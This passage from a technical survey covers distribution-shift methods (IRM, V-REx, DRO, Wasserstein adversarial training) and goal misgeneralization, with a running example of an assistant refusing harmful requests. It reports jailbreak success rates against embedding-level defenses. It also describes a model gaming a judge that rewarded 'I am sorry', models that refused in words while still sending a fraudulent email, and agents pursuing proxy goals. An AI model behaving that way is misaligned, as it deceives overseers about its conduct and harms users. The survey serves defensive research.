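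Negative weights still apply only to existing examples. If tool use makes up 1% of one training environment and 2% of another, weights of −7 and 8 raise it to 9%, higher than any mixture of the two could. If tool use is missing from both, it stays at zero whatever the weights. IRM has the same limit, because its penalty depends only on the training examples. Some weights also don't describe a possible environment. If the shares were 1% and 30%, weights of 2 and −1 would give tool use a probability of −28%.

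Both penalties also fall to zero when a model fits all its training examples perfectly, because the loss is then zero in every environment. Memorization therefore weakens these penalties much as it weakens reweighting.

Risk extrapolation can also fail when some environments are harder than others. If one hospital's records contain more errors, even an ideal model has a higher loss there, and forcing the losses to be equal makes the model worse on the cleaner records. Krueger and colleagues found that their method did poorly in simulations of this kind, where IRM succeeded, but did better than IRM when the mix of inputs also changed between environments. They also tried 340 settings of each method on strongly unbalanced versions of the colored digits. IRM never beat guessing, and V-REx beat it with only 2.0% to 23.7% of the settings, depending on what was unbalanced.

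### How many environments the bet needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyze data with invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. They assume unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective rather than a shortage of examples.

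If the inputs are a linear combination of these features and the model is linear, IRM finds the right solution only when there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, a model can combine several changing features into one that looks stable. Suppose there are two environmental features, and their averages for positive examples are 1 and 3 in one environment and 3 and 1 in the other, with the signs reversed for negative examples. The sum of the two features then averages 4 for positive examples in both environments, so a classifier that uses the sum passes IRM's test. It also has a lower training loss than a classifier that uses only invariant features, because it has more information. In a new environment where both features average −1 for positive examples, the sum predicts the wrong label.

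A third training environment with averages of 2 and 1 would expose this combination. But conversations can differ in length, tone, format, topic, language, available tools and many other features, which would far outnumber any set of training environments. Krueger and colleagues' guarantee for risk extrapolation is similarly demanding, requiring three different interventions on every input variable in the linear case.

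For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a stronger negative result. They construct a model that uses only invariant features on inputs close to the training environments and behaves like an ERM model everywhere else. With many environmental features, the model uses only invariant features on almost all of the training data, so its penalty is close to zero. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ERM model on almost all inputs. If the environmental features' relation to the label is reversed there, the model gets nearly every answer wrong.

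The proof shows that such a model exists and scores well on the objective, but not that training usually finds it. Still, IRM gives no reason to prefer a truly invariant model over this one. Training environments that covered the full range of possible variation would rule it out, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM or DRO would then do as well as IRM. The same results hold for V-REx and several related methods.

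### Comparisons with ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether these methods help in practice. Both researchers also co-wrote the IRM paper. They built DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets that each contain several environments, such as photos, cartoons and sketches of the same objects. They held out one environment at a time, trained on the rest, and gave nine methods the same networks and the same number of attempts to find good settings. This took 45,900 training runs.

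No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than about one percentage point. With settings chosen on data from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. The best method, which matches feature statistics across environments, averaged 67.2%. ERM did better here than in earlier publications, probably because of a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation.

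The choice of settings explains much of IRM's earlier success. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% on the colored digits and ERM scored 52.0%, averaged across the held-out environments. When they chose settings using the test environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. Developers preparing a model for unknown situations have no test environment. Good settings are also hard to guess. *Fishr* (2021) reports that the original experiment used a random search over 50 trials to choose its settings, including a penalty strength of about 91,257.

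*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swapped the roles of the two features, making color reliable and shape misleading. The two problems are statistically the same, but the practical version of IRM failed more clearly on the swapped one. Its success on the original digits therefore depends partly on how the network processes shape and color.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't conclude that invariance is useless. Each method assumes a different kind of invariance, and nobody can test that assumption before seeing the new environment. They also question whether a model trained only on photos should be expected to recognize cartoons, when collecting a few labeled cartoons would be easier. V-REx did no better than IRM, and stayed within one point of ERM on the four DomainBed datasets where Krueger and colleagues tested it.

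### Customer records and intensive care

More recent results on business and medical data are slightly more favorable. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on two tasks. One was to predict which customers of an American online retailer would stop buying. The training customers joined before the company's first "buy one, get two free" promotion, and the test customers joined after it. The other was to predict which of about 8,000 intensive care patients would die in the hospital, with training data from three US regions and test data from a fourth.

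The table shows the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a random customer who left than for one who stayed, or for a random patient who died than for one who survived. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Customers leaving | Patient deaths |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.659 | 0.852 |
| IRM | 0.662 | 0.881 |
| Group DRO | 0.670 | 0.868 |
| Mixup | 0.660 | 0.881 |
| Duan and colleagues' own DRO | 0.689 | 0.914 |

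IRM hardly helped on the customer data. Before the promotion, customers who received large discounts by email were more likely to leave, but afterwards they were less likely to. All the training data came from before the promotion, so comparing training environments could not show that this link would reverse. A feature can pass every invariance test that the training data allow and still lead to wrong predictions later.

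The gain in predicting patient deaths is larger, but it may have little to do with invariance, because Mixup, which blends pairs of training examples, did equally well. Duan and colleagues attribute the gain to the type of shift. They believe the regions differ mainly in their mix of patients, and they recommend IRM for such cases. Krueger and colleagues argue that IRM has nothing to correct when only the mix of inputs changes, because the relation between inputs and answers is already the same everywhere. Both methods may instead have reduced overfitting to a small dataset, which would explain why they had the same score.

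Duan and colleagues' own method did best on both tasks. It creates altered examples that make the current model fail and then trains on them, so unlike reweighting and IRM, it can go beyond the existing data.

### Refusals that don't depend on wording

For language models, an environment can be a way of presenting a request. An assistant should decline to help with a fraud whether the request comes as a plain question, as part of a story or in a multiple-choice test. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies invariance methods to this problem and finds that the usual penalty can make a model less safe.

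However, developers can't grade all answer formats equally well. A program can check a multiple-choice answer exactly. For an open-ended answer, training usually relies on another language model's judgment, which can be wrong and which the trained model can learn to exploit. Models also tend to do better on the formats that are easy to check.

A variance penalty treats the two formats alike, so it can shrink the gap by improving the worse one or by damaging the better one. Suppose the loss is 0.1 on multiple-choice questions and 0.5 on open-ended ones, and the objective is

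$$\tfrac12(R_a+R_o)+\tfrac{\lambda}{4}(R_a-R_o)^2$$

where $R_a$ is the multiple-choice loss and $R_o$ the open-ended loss. With $\lambda=5$, the objective is 0.50. If the model becomes worse at multiple choice, so that $R_a$ rises to 0.3, the objective falls to 0.45. Wang and colleagues prove that such harmful steps exist whenever $\lambda$ is larger than one divided by the gap, which is 2.5 here, unless the two losses can only change together.

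Krueger and colleagues had described the same property as a strength. On the colored digits, the model does well in training by using color as a shortcut, so it has to do worse there to stop using it. But an assistant may do well on multiple-choice questions because it recognizes harm correctly, and one can't tell from the size of the gap whether it does or is relying on a shortcut.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, anchor invariance regularization (AIR), relies on developers to decide. They name the format with reliable grading as the anchor and use the penalty

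$$\sum_{c\ne a}\big(R_c-\mathrm{sg}[R_a]\big)^2$$

where $c$ runs over the other formats. The operator sg, for "stop-gradient", makes training treat the anchor's loss as a fixed number. The penalty can then pull the open-ended loss toward the anchor's, but gives no incentive to make the anchor worse. The anchor can still change indirectly, because all formats share the same parameters.

Training pushes open-ended answers to improve when they score worse than the anchor and holds them back when they score better. It treats a better score as a sign that the model has found a way to fool the judge, so a model that really was better at open-ended answers would be held back too.

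The experiments trained Qwen2.5-14B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces the better ones. The prompts covered harmful requests, moral dilemmas and school mathematics. Each problem had several versions, and the table shows the percentage of problems for which a model handled every version correctly. "New" prompts came from different generator models and construction methods.

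| Training | Safety, familiar | Safety, new | Moral, familiar | Moral, new | Math, familiar | Math, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.2 | 13.7 | 34.3 | 14.7 | 64.6 | 40.7 |
| GRPO with V-REx | 35.4 | 8.8 | 7.2 | 3.7 | 60.7 | 42.5 |
| GRPO with AIR | 84.6 | 60.8 | 59.9 | 47.8 | 63.7 | 61.1 |

Averaged over the three subjects, AIR raised this percentage by 12.71 points on familiar prompts and by 33.49 points on new ones. V-REx lowered it on both. The drop was small in mathematics, where a program can check most answers and the formats differ less in reliability. All three models trained on the same groups of prompts, so the difference between them cannot come from the extra data. With a second reinforcement learning method, AIR also raised the percentage on new prompts, from 30.2% to 54.8%.

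The measure is strict. A model that handled each prompt correctly 85% of the time, independently, would get all eight versions of a problem right only 27% of the time. Low scores therefore exaggerate how often a model would fail in ordinary use, but the measure suits safety testing because an attacker needs only one version that works.

In a further test, Wang and colleagues replaced the judge for open-ended answers with a program that gave full marks for phrases such as "I am sorry". With GRPO alone, the model soon earned nearly perfect rewards but did badly with a stricter judge. With AIR, it earned the same rewards and also did well with the stricter judge, because reliable grading in another format partly made up for the useless grading of open-ended answers.

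The new prompts covered the same three subjects and didn't include new languages, tool use or multistep tasks, so the 33-point gain is evidence only about new wording and formats.

### Consistency training

Consistency training has a similar goal but doesn't compare losses. It trains a model to respond to an altered prompt as it does to the plain version, when both should get the same answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses it against jailbreaks and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Qin and colleagues' self-distillation is closely related, since it trains a model to answer a Bengali request as it would if it were also given the English version.

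The method doesn't require collecting examples of refusals, but it reproduces whatever the model does with the plain prompt. If the assistant already helps with a certain fraud when asked plainly, consistency training will teach it to help as readily when the request is part of a story. The training can also remove differences in behavior that should remain, such as looking something up only when a browser is available.

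Developers could use both consistency training and AIR to connect English chat with Hausa or tool use, as long as they write Hausa or tool-use versions of the training prompts. This data augmentation, rather than the invariance penalty, enlarges the support of the training data. The penalty affects what the model learns from the added prompts, and it made a large difference in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

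## Adversarial training and uncertainty sets that move data points

At each step, adversarial training searches for a small change to an example that makes the model fail, then trains the model on the altered example. In augmentation and consistency training, by contrast, developers decide in advance how to alter the training prompts. Mathematically, adversarial training is a form of DRO whose uncertainty set can contain inputs that never appeared in training.

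### The cost of moving probability

These sets use the Wasserstein distance, which treats a distribution as a pile of sand. The distance between two distributions is the least work that turns one pile into the other:

$$W_c(P,Q)=\inf_{M\in\Pi(P,Q)}\;\mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z')\sim M}\big[c(Z,Z')\big]$$

Here $M$ is a plan for moving probability from $P$ to $Q$, $\Pi(P,Q)$ is the set of all such plans, and $c$ is the cost of moving one unit of probability from one point to another.

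Suppose half the training inputs are at 0 on a line, half are at 1, and none are at 2. The table compares the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance when the transport cost is the distance moved.

| Shares at 0, 1 and 2 | KL divergence (nats) | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% (training) | 0 | 0 |
| 40%, 60%, 0% | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 50%, 40%, 10% | infinite | 0.1 |

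No KL set with a finite radius includes the distribution in the last row. A Wasserstein set of radius 0.1 does, because moving 10% of the probability by one unit gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1. If the third point were at 11 instead of 2, the same radius would allow only 1% of the probability to move there, but the KL divergence would stay the same because it doesn't depend on where the points are.

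*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) describes a useful refinement that sets an infinite cost for changing an example's answer, so a moved example keeps the answer it had. This avoids the problem with total variation sets, which can pair a new request with any answer. But as in data augmentation, the original answer has to be right for the changed request. A request for help committing a fraud and one for help detecting it can differ by a single word, and only the first calls for a refusal.

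### Searching near each example

Finding the worst distribution in a Wasserstein set looks harder than finding the worst set of weights. Sinha and colleagues use a duality result that reduces it to a separate search around each training example:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{z_0\sim P}\Big[\sup_{z}\{\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\}\Big]\Big\}$$

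The radius is $\rho$, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty on distance, so a smaller $\gamma$ lets the search move an example further. Suppose an example sits at $z_0=1$, the loss nearby is $2z$, and the penalty is $\gamma$ times the squared distance. When $\gamma=10$, the best move is 0.1 to the right, which raises the loss from 2 to 2.2 and incurs a penalty of 0.1. When $\gamma=1$, the best move is a full unit to the right, which raises the loss to 4 and incurs a penalty of 1.

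Their training procedure fixes the penalty per unit of change to an example. It changes each example in small steps that increase the loss minus the total penalty, then updates the model on the result. Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ERM. If the loss is smooth and the penalty rate is high enough, the penalized loss has a single peak, so the procedure finds the worst change efficiently. They can then also compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss. At lower penalty rates this guarantee no longer holds, and for networks that use ReLUs, a very common component, finding the exact worst change is NP-hard.

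Ordinary adversarial training gives every example the same maximum change. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a special case of Wasserstein DRO and studies another, in which the examples share a budget for changes. Images that the model already gets wrong can then be left alone, and others changed more. Fine-tuning image classifiers this way made them more robust to shared-budget changes without making them less robust to the ordinary kind. The budget in the tests was 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3%, which is far less than the change needed to turn a daytime photo into a night-time one.

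The search can also miss the model's errors, because the input with the highest loss need not be one the model gets wrong (Robey, 2024, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*). If a classifier with 1,000 categories spreads its confidence almost evenly but slightly favors the right category, its loss is about 6.9 even though its answer is correct. If it gives 49% to the right category and 51% to a wrong one, its answer is wrong but its loss is only about 0.7. A search for high loss would select the first case. Robey proposes a separate search for each wrong category, to find the change that most favors it.

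### What a larger radius gains and costs

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, work out what the radius does to the loss in use. Let $P_S$ be the training distribution, $P_T$ the distribution in use, and $L$ the fastest rate at which the loss can rise as an input moves. Their upper bound on ERM's excess loss, compared with the best possible decision for $P_T$, contains the term $L\,W(P_S,P_T)$. For Wasserstein DRO with radius $r$, two terms replace it:

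$$L\inf_{P:\,W(P,P_S)\le r}W(P,P_T)\;+\;\Lambda_r$$

The first term depends on the distance from the edge of the uncertainty set to $P_T$, and falls to zero once the set includes $P_T$. The penalty $\Lambda_r$ is how much the worst case in the set raises the loss of the decision that is best for the training distribution. It grows with the radius and can be as large as $Lr$, which would cancel the gain.

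This happens in one of their examples. The training data consist of the single value $z=1$, and the loss of a decision $x$ between 0 and 1 is $|1-xz|$. ERM chooses $x=1$, and so does DRO with any radius below 1. The larger set doesn't change the decision, because guarding against values above 1 requires a smaller $x$ and guarding against values below 1 requires a larger one.

Li and colleagues also simulated a shop that orders two products and loses more money when it runs out of the second. DRO guards against the worst case, so it ordered more of the second product. This helped when demand for that product rose, but when demand rose mainly for the first product, DRO became worse than ERM as the radius grew. A Wasserstein set of this kind protects most against shifts in the direction that would increase losses most, and the actual shift may be in a different direction.

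They compare DRO with robust satisficing, which sets an acceptable loss and limits how fast the loss can rise with distance. Robust satisficing has no radius, so it can do better than DRO when the shift is much larger than expected. But it did worse than ERM overall in the test where the size of the shift was known and its direction was not.

Knowing the size of a shift makes DRO much easier to use. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) used Wasserstein DRO in a simulation to choose sites for an experiment whose results should apply elsewhere. At the largest shift, DRO's average error was 2.61 test-score points, compared with 8.97 for an earlier method. With no shift, DRO's error was slightly higher than the earlier method's, at 0.40 against 0.37. The simulation gave DRO the correct value for the shift, which developers of a language model would not have.

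### Learning what a shift looks like

A more direct approach is to learn how the new situations differ from the old ones and search only among changes of that kind. Robey trains a network $G$ that takes an image $x$ and a setting $\delta$ and returns the same scene under different conditions, such as different lighting. The classifier $f$ then minimizes

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\big(f(G(x,\delta)),y\big)\Big]$$

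where $\Delta$ is the range of settings. To learn $G$, Robey uses two collections of images, for example one from the day and one from the night. The collections don't need to show the same scenes.

The table gives accuracy in percent on images from the new conditions. One version of the method trains on several random settings for each image, and another searches for the worst setting. The last row uses a $G$ learned from a different collection of traffic signs.

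| Task | ERM | Adversarial training | Learned shift, random | Learned shift, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, low to high contrast | 35.2 | 32.9 | 62.1 | 40.7 |
| House numbers, bright to dark | 33.3 | 30.6 | 63.2 | 19.3 |
| House numbers, changed hue | 67.8 | 68.6 | 64.2 | 51.6 |
| Traffic signs, night to day | 65.0 | 67.6 | 82.0 | 74.8 |
| Traffic signs, low to high contrast | 67.0 | 69.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
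| Other traffic signs, light to dark | 47.6 | 43.6 | 72.4 | 67.8 |

Ordinary adversarial training hardly helped. In 11 of 12 single-dataset tests, it was within three points of ERM, and in the other it did 12 points worse. It protects against small changes to individual pixels, which are very different from a change in lighting.

The learned shift did better partly because the network $G$ had learned from images of the new conditions, which the other two methods were not trained on. A test on traffic signs in snow is fairer because every method trained on the same images, with either no snow or very light snow. $G$ learned to turn one kind into the other. In the heaviest snow, classifiers trained with $G$ were almost 15 points more accurate than the rest, so the learned change carried over to more severe versions of the same condition.

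Searching for the worst setting often did worse than choosing settings at random. A third version, which tried ten random settings and kept the one with the highest loss, also tended to do slightly worse than trying one. Robey suggests that variety may matter more than difficulty when the model of the shift is good. The quality of that model also matters, since an early version of $G$ that produced only noise gave no improvement over ordinary training.

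In separate experiments, Robey compared a learned shift with invariance methods. This version of the learned shift also requires the classifier to give similar outputs for an image and its altered copy, much like consistency training. The table shows percent accuracy in new environments.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Learned shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 73.3 | 60.9 | 94.8 |
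| Satellite images | 51.3 | 51.1 | 52.3 |
| Colored digits | 36.7 | 40.3 | 68.5 |
| Photos, cartoons, paintings and sketches | 83.0 | 81.5 | 85.6 |

The hospitals' images differ largely in color and brightness, which the network learned to vary. This may explain why the method succeeded on them, although Wiles and colleagues found that random color changes lowered accuracy on this kind of data. The method gained only one point on the satellite images. The consistency requirement also mattered, since adding altered images to the training data without this requirement gave 48.3% on the colored digits, 20 points less than the full method.

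For the assistant, $G$ could be a translation system for Hausa and a program that adds tools to a conversation for tool use. Developers would then be doing data augmentation, and they could also search for the translation or set of tools that causes the most failures. Robey's results suggest trying random translations and tool sets first.

### Is a Hausa request near an English one?

Without a learned model of the shift, the distance measure determines which altered examples the search can consider. If distance is the number of changed letters, a Hausa translation is far from its English original because almost every word differs. A radius large enough to include the translation would also include countless unrelated sentences and nonsense strings, and nothing would direct the search to the translation.

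Tool definitions can add hundreds of words to a prompt without changing the request. Developers could define the distance between prompts so that including tool definitions adds almost nothing to it, and then even a small radius would cover prompts with tools. But they would first have to think of tools and write realistic definitions, so they would still have to identify the new situation themselves.

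Measuring distance between the model's internal activations seems more promising. If a model understands Hausa well, a request and its Hausa translation may have similar activations, and a small radius could cover both. But such a model probably already refuses many harmful requests in Hausa. Oppong and colleagues measured weak refusal signals in African languages, which suggests that the models that need the most help may have the largest distances between a request and its translation.

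Ivanova found that a model barely separated harmful from harmless prompts in Bashkir. An uncertainty set wide enough to reach the harmful Bashkir prompts from English would probably include many harmless ones too.

Wasserstein sets can also describe uncertainty about what happens after an agent acts. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains a method that puts a separate set around the predicted outcomes of each action in each state. This could prepare an assistant for a browser that returns pages slightly different from those in training. It would not prepare the assistant for a tool with entirely unfamiliar outcomes unless the chosen distance placed those outcomes close to familiar ones.

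### Altering embeddings and activations

Text has no small steps between one word and the next, and searching over real text at every training step is expensive. Language models, however, convert each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and training can change those numbers slightly. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, build on three defenses that do this:

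- **CAT** looks for a small change to the embeddings of a harmful request that makes a harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to prefer a refusal despite the change. It also trains on ordinary requests so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.
- **CAPO** uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It has no ordinary requests and relies on keeping the model close to its original behavior.
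- **MixAT** combines changed embeddings with changes to the text itself.

The altered embeddings usually match no real word, but the resulting robustness carries over to real text. Without these defenses, Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 80% of direct harmful requests and to 77.5% of requests inside jailbreaks written by people. After CAT, both rates were 2.5%. Protection was less even against prompts produced by automated methods, where the rate fell from 95% to 2.5% on one set and from 87.5% to 32.5% on another.

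Latent adversarial training changes activations deeper inside the model. Zhang and colleagues say this can reduce harmful behavior without anyone finding the prompts that cause it. If using Hausa or a browser weakens the assistant's refusal signal, training could weaken the same signal on English chat requests and teach the assistant to refuse anyway. This would not require any Hausa or browser examples.

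How well this would work is uncertain, because in Gupta and colleagues' experiments with tools, restoring the signal stopped most unsafe calls in only one of the five models.

### Adding reweighting to adversarial training

Moving data points and reweighting them can be combined. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, define a distance that adds the cost of doing both:

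$$D_f^c(Q\,\|\,P)=\inf_{R}\big\{D_f(R\,\|\,P)+W_c(R,Q)\big\}$$

The intermediate distribution $R$ reweights $P$, and moving the points of $R$ gives $Q$. In the example on the line, changing the weights from 50% and 50% to 40% and 60% gives a KL divergence of 0.02. Moving 10% of the weight from point 1 to point 2 adds 0.1, for a total of 0.12. Birrell and Shen prove that, for classifiers, training on enough examples comes close to solving the same problem for the full training distribution. This guarantee covers only the set around that distribution, and a new situation may lie outside the set.

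WARDEN, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, applies this idea to language models. It leaves the search for altered embeddings unchanged and replaces the average of the resulting losses $\ell_i$ with a worst case over a KL set. For a batch of $B$ altered requests, it minimizes

$$\lambda\epsilon+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\exp\!\left(\frac{\ell_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the radius, $\kappa$ keeps the calculation stable, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the weights favor high losses. With only two requests in a batch, a radius of 0.1 lets the weights move from 50% and 50% to at most about 28% and 72%.

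The tests used 40 harmful requests, presented in the four ways described above, and 40 simple harmless ones. The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests that succeeded and the score on the harmless ones, before and after adding the reweighting. The results are for the version of WARDEN that recalculates $\lambda$ at every step.

| Model and defense | Attack success, no defense | With defense | With defense and WARDEN | Harmless requests |
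|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 85.6 | 22.6 | 12.1 | 97.5 → 47.5 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 85.0 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 100 → 95 |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 85.0 | 44.1 | 20.6 | 97.5 → 95 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 11.3 | 10.6 | 6.5 | 97.5 → 97.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 11.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 85 → 97.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 5.0 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 100 → 100 |

For Zephyr and Mistral, adversarial training itself brought most of the improvement. Reweighting helped most where adversarial training had left many attacks successful, as with CAPO on Mistral. Some of the other differences are tiny, such as the drop from 6.3% to 4.5% on Llama-3, which is less than one request in 40.

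Reweighting can make a model more resistant to attacks but less useful. On Zephyr, it nearly halved the attack success rate, but the score on harmless requests fell by half. The score on a general knowledge test fell by less than two points, so that test would not have revealed the problem. On Llama-3, a version of WARDEN that gradually learns $\lambda$ stopped every attack but lowered the score on harmless requests from 100% to 65%. With MixAT, which was already strong, WARDEN stopped the last successful attacks on Zephyr and raised the score on harmless requests from 97.5% to 100%.

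The strength of the reweighting needs careful tuning. For CAPO on Mistral, a radius of about 0.1 worked best, and more attacks succeeded at larger radii. When $\lambda$ was fixed at 5, attacks succeeded 53.6% of the time, more often than with CAPO alone. Zhang and colleagues chose different settings for each model, with radii from 0.05 to 0.8. WARDEN adds little computing time to the defenses it builds on, but developers may need many training runs to find good settings.

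The experiments did not include other languages or tool use. Zhang and colleagues note that giving more weight to difficult examples does not guarantee robustness to attacks very different from those in training. WARDEN can only choose among the altered requests that the underlying search finds.

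## Preventing misgeneralized goals

A model can fail in a new situation because it doesn't know what to do there, or because it keeps its skills but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. The second failure is called goal misgeneralization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which the goal that developers give the model is an imperfect version of what they want. With goal misgeneralization, the model can learn the wrong goal even if the training signal is right on every example.

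The assistant in the running example could have this problem. Suppose its developers want it not to help with harm, but it has learned to write a refusal whenever a request looks harmful. In English chat without tools, both goals lead to the same answers. If the assistant has an email account, however, it could write a refusal and still send the fraudulent email, as some models did in the tests with tools. Writing a refusal is a proxy goal, an unintended goal that leads to nearly the same behavior as the intended one during training. The request with the email account is a distinguishing situation, meaning one where pursuing the proxy goal gives a clearly worse result under the intended goal. Whether reweighting can correct the assistant's goal depends on whether its training data contain such situations.

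### The agent that ran past the coin

In the best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gives points, and it gives 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

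Getting the coin earned the same reward as running to the end in every training level. The two goals therefore had the same loss under any weighting of those levels, so neither importance weighting nor DRO could have favored the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem without any extra weight on those levels, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

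The new levels don't have to cover every possible position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes repeating the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level during training. The resulting agent could collect coins anywhere. A maze game required more variation. Langosco and colleagues placed cheese within a region around the upper right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

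In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward didn't distinguish between color and shape, so the choice came from the agent's tendency to rely on color.

### Regret and two theorems

Ordinary training can produce the wrong goal even when the data contain some distinguishing situations. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove when this can happen and test a remedy. They call the rule by which an agent chooses its actions a policy, and the total reward it earns its return, with later rewards counting slightly less. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, the regret is the shortfall from the best possible policy:

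$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best at the proxy goal has regret above a chosen constant $C$ under the true goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best at the proxy goal is also best at the true goal.

Suppose distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of use, and returns range from 0 to 1. Training rarely finds the best policy, so assume it stops at one whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The first theorem is that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, this policy may fully pursue the proxy goal. Its average return in use is then more than $\beta C$ below the best.

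For example, a mouse might be trained to find cheese in mazes, with the cheese in the top left corner in 99.9% of the training levels. Training stops once the average return is within 1% of the best possible. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets 1 when the cheese is there and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.999, compared with 1 for a mouse that always goes to the cheese. The difference is a tenth of the allowed margin, so training can stop with the corner-seeking policy. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of the levels the mouse meets after training, that policy averages only 0.1.

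Reweighting can help here because the training data includes some distinguishing levels. If each counts 11 times, they make up about 1.1% of the total weight, and the corner-seeking policy no longer passes. If they make up half the weight, a policy can pass only if it fails in at most 2% of them. The theorem shows that a proxy-seeking policy can pass, but not that training is likely to find one.

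Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimizing the worst-case regret instead:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\;G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Here $\Lambda$ can be any distribution over levels, and $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average regret under $\Lambda$. According to the second theorem, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there.

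The proof relies on the agent seeing which level it is in, which means some policy plays every level optimally and has zero regret on all of them. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on the worst distribution, and therefore at most $\varepsilon$ on every other distribution. The corner-seeking mouse exceeds this bound because its regret is 1 on levels where the cheese is outside the corner. If an agent sees only part of its level, there may be no policy that is optimal on every level, and the guarantee is then weaker.

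The objective resembles distributionally robust optimization (DRO), but its worst case covers every level the game allows, including levels with zero probability in training. DRO usually excludes those levels. With that restriction, the same argument would guarantee the mouse's good behavior only on levels that could appear in training. If the cheese had always been in the corner during training, there would be no guarantee for levels where it is elsewhere.

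### Why the worst-case return is not enough

Preparing for the levels with the lowest return fails if some levels are impossible, though it might seem simpler than calculating regret. The table adds a third kind of level, which is impossible because walls block every path to the cheese.

| Level | Return of cheese-seeking policy | Return of corner-seeking policy | Best possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
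| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both policies have a worst-case return of 0, so maximizing worst-case return gives no reason to prefer either. Their worst-case regrets, however, are 0 and 1. Both policies have zero regret on the impossible levels because no policy could do better there.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training on the levels with the lowest returns. For most training mixes, about 80% of the selected levels were impossible and about 18% were ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even on the ordinary levels, probably because they hardly ever received a reward to learn from.

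Group DRO has a similar weakness when one group is harder than the others, as the speech recognition experiments showed. A harmless question in Hausa that no current model can answer well would have a high loss whatever goal the assistant had learned, so giving such questions more weight would not teach the assistant to refuse fraud.

### Replaying levels and editing them

The main experiments compare reweighting to creating new situations. In two of the games, the intended goal is to find the cheese. The proxy goal is going to the corner in one game and going to a dish that usually holds the cheese in the other. In the third game, the agent uses keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is useful, but the distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

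Ordinary training draws new levels from a fixed mix. The first alternative, prioritized level replay, stores the 4,096 levels on which the agent's estimated regret is highest and trains on those. This is a form of reweighting because it can repeat a level but cannot create one that the training mix never contains.

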